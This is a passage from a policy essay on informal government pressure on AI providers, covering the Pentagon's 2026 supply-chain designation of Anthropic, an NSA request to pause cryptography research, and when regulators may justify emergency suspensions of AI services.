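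*Vullo* protects speech, so it is little help to a provider that officials are pressing to add an age check. It matters more when officials object to what a chatbot says about politics, although American courts have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech. In their December 2025 letter, state attorneys general asked for safeguards against harm and did not demand that chatbots favour a political view, so the letter seems fairly safe under *Vullo*.

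Even a clear legal right may be hard to use. Reid, in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, studied the public threats that Brendan Carr, chairman of the US communications regulator, made against television broadcasters. The broadcasters took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's show off the air and later brought it back. Reid considers the threats flagrantly unlawful, but found that the legal remedies against officials were weak and that much depended on companies refusing to comply. A large AI provider can withstand the consequences of refusing, but a small developer often can't. In June 2026, American legislators from both parties proposed a law against such pressure, the JAWBONE Act, which Reason (2026) took as a sign that both parties had faced it.

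### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic after a contract dispute. This differed from ordinary regulation because the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, was a customer, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a safety rule. But the case tests how far officials can go against an AI provider that refuses a demand.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The department wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead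 use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The table compares the California ruling of 27 August with the appeals court's ruling of 25 September, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

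| Test | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No: the law covers covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes: a broader 2018 law requires no bad motive |
| Notice | Unlawful: no urgency justified skipping it | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
| Reasons | A pretext, prepared after the decision | "Ample support" for a security risk |
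| Like treatment | Punished for criticising the government | Excluded for refusing an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

The courts' rulings on legal basis don't conflict, because they concern different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law, but held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority thought Anthropic met this test, however good its intentions, because it changes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

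They do disagree about why Hegseth acted. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the majority stressed at the hearing that Claude was unpredictable and a "black box". That is true of every advanced model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's was no riskier than the others. Anthropic's refusal and the department's loss of trust in the company set it apart.

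For a military buyer, the refusal is a relevant difference. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan on using a tool whose maker may object to the next operation. Criticism in the press is not a relevant difference, yet the department's four-page risk memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons. The official who wrote the memo was also negotiating the contract. In both respects, the case resembles the inspector who can't separate a firm's conduct from its attitude.

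The severity of the response is harder to defend than the decision to stop buying. Both sides accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The narrower law requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that anyone had considered one. The department replied that ending its own contract would leave Claude in its contractors' systems. The appeals court accepted, under the 2018 law, that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow study of every use. But the department could have quickly written a page explaining why the ordinary rules on subcontractors would not work. The government also admitted that it had no statutory basis for the ban on all business with military contractors.

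Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the label. Those terms leave a supplier little room to negotiate. The majority answered that judges should be slow to second-guess the military. The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

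On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, only one of the two designations stands.

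### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government networks and spies on foreign ones, doesn't regulate AI companies. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Unreleased models from both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies had told the government.

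The agency had an obvious reason to ask, because nobody can withdraw an attack on a widely used algorithm once it is public, and replacing the algorithm takes years. Wu thinks informal pressure is most useful when the facts are new and uncertain, as they are here. A formal rule would take months to write and might reveal which algorithms are weak.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause by two American companies could leave the weaknesses for someone less scrupulous to find. Defenders also need the research to know what to replace.

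The request is hard to assess under the five tests because no order is public. An agency can make a request without special powers or published reasons, and a court then has no decision to annul. Bambauer's later test depends mainly on whether the request carried a threat, and none has come to light. But the government has power over both companies because it is a large customer. After the supply-chain designation and the June export controls, Anthropic in particular might take a polite request as a threat.

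So far the evidence suggests that the government was persuading the companies rather than coercing them. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They may have felt free to decline, or they may have agreed to something in private. If the government later penalised either company for continuing, its request would look much more like the start of coercion.

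### When to start at the top

A regulator can sometimes justify stopping a service before trying anything milder. The harm should be grave or irreversible, and likely to happen before a milder measure could work. The suspension order should expire soon unless the regulator renews it with better evidence, and a court should be able to review it promptly.

A simple calculation shows why the last two conditions matter. Suppose that a dangerous fault would do 10 units of harm a day, and that a suspension would do 1 unit of harm a day to users and the provider. If the regulator must decide now, suspending the service is worthwhile whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds 10 percent. But if a regulator suspends services when that chance is 15 percent, there will be no fault in about 85 of every 100 cases. When the possible harm is graver, it makes sense to act on weaker evidence, so more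 providers will be suspended for faults that don't exist. A time limit and a quick review reduce the harm from those mistakes.

Regulators need separate evidence that a case is urgent, because officials can call almost anything urgent. American courts accept, for example, that the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, since the group would otherwise move it. A similar argument would apply to a provider about to publish the weights of a model that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, but not to a missing privacy notice, which a company can correct next week without much further damage.

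The exclusion of Anthropic fits these conditions poorly. It had no end date, and the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. The delay suggests that officials had time to hear the company first, although it doesn't prove that the danger was invented, because a military can't replace its software immediately. The California court found that a hearing could have corrected the officials' mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation.

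### Three measures under the five tests

The table applies the tests to the summons, the public reprimand and the emergency suspension, as regulators typically use them.

| Test | Summons | Public reprimand | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Often broad; in China a suspected risk can be enough | Usually clear for formal findings, less so for criticism in the press | Needs an explicit emergency power |
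| Notice | The company can answer at the meeting, if it knows the accusation beforehand | Easy to give by showing the company a draft | Often comes after the service has stopped |
| Reasons | Often spoken and private | Published, so others can check them | Written, but based on early evidence |
| Like treatment | Outsiders can rarely check | Outsiders can compare published cases | Outsiders can check whether competitors with the same fault stayed online |
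| Review | Often no decision to challenge | A court can correct the record but not undo the publicity | A court can restore the service, but perhaps too late |

A summons is the mildest measure and the hardest to check. A single one does a company little harm, but a regulator could summon its critics more often than its friends for years without anyone noticing. The regulator could prevent most of this by sending a written agenda in advance, keeping a short record and publishing it after six months with business secrets removed. Bambauer considers this kind of transparency among the remedies for informal pressure. Companies might speak less freely if they knew the record would be published, which is a reason to delay publication rather than abandon it.

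The main gap in protection against reprimands is that a company may have few rights when the only harm is to its reputation. Under American law, officials who give a company a damaging label generally owe it a fair procedure only if the label also takes away a legal right or shuts the company out of its business. In August 2026 the appeals court in Washington held that the government should have given Hesai, which it had listed as a "Chinese military company", notice and a chance to reply, partly because the listing made Hesai ineligible for some government contracts. A chatbot provider that loses half its customers after a press release might have no right to either. Regulators can still let the company comment on a draft, as Britain's ICO does before it issues a reprimand.

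A regulator can't give much notice of an emergency suspension, so whether the suspension is arbitrary depends most on what happens afterwards. The regulator should hold the hearing it skipped as soon as possible, as EU product safety law requires, and the court should review the suspension quickly. OpenAI could wait more than a year for the Rome court's ruling on its fine because ChatGPT was still running, but few providers could wait that long with their service switched off.
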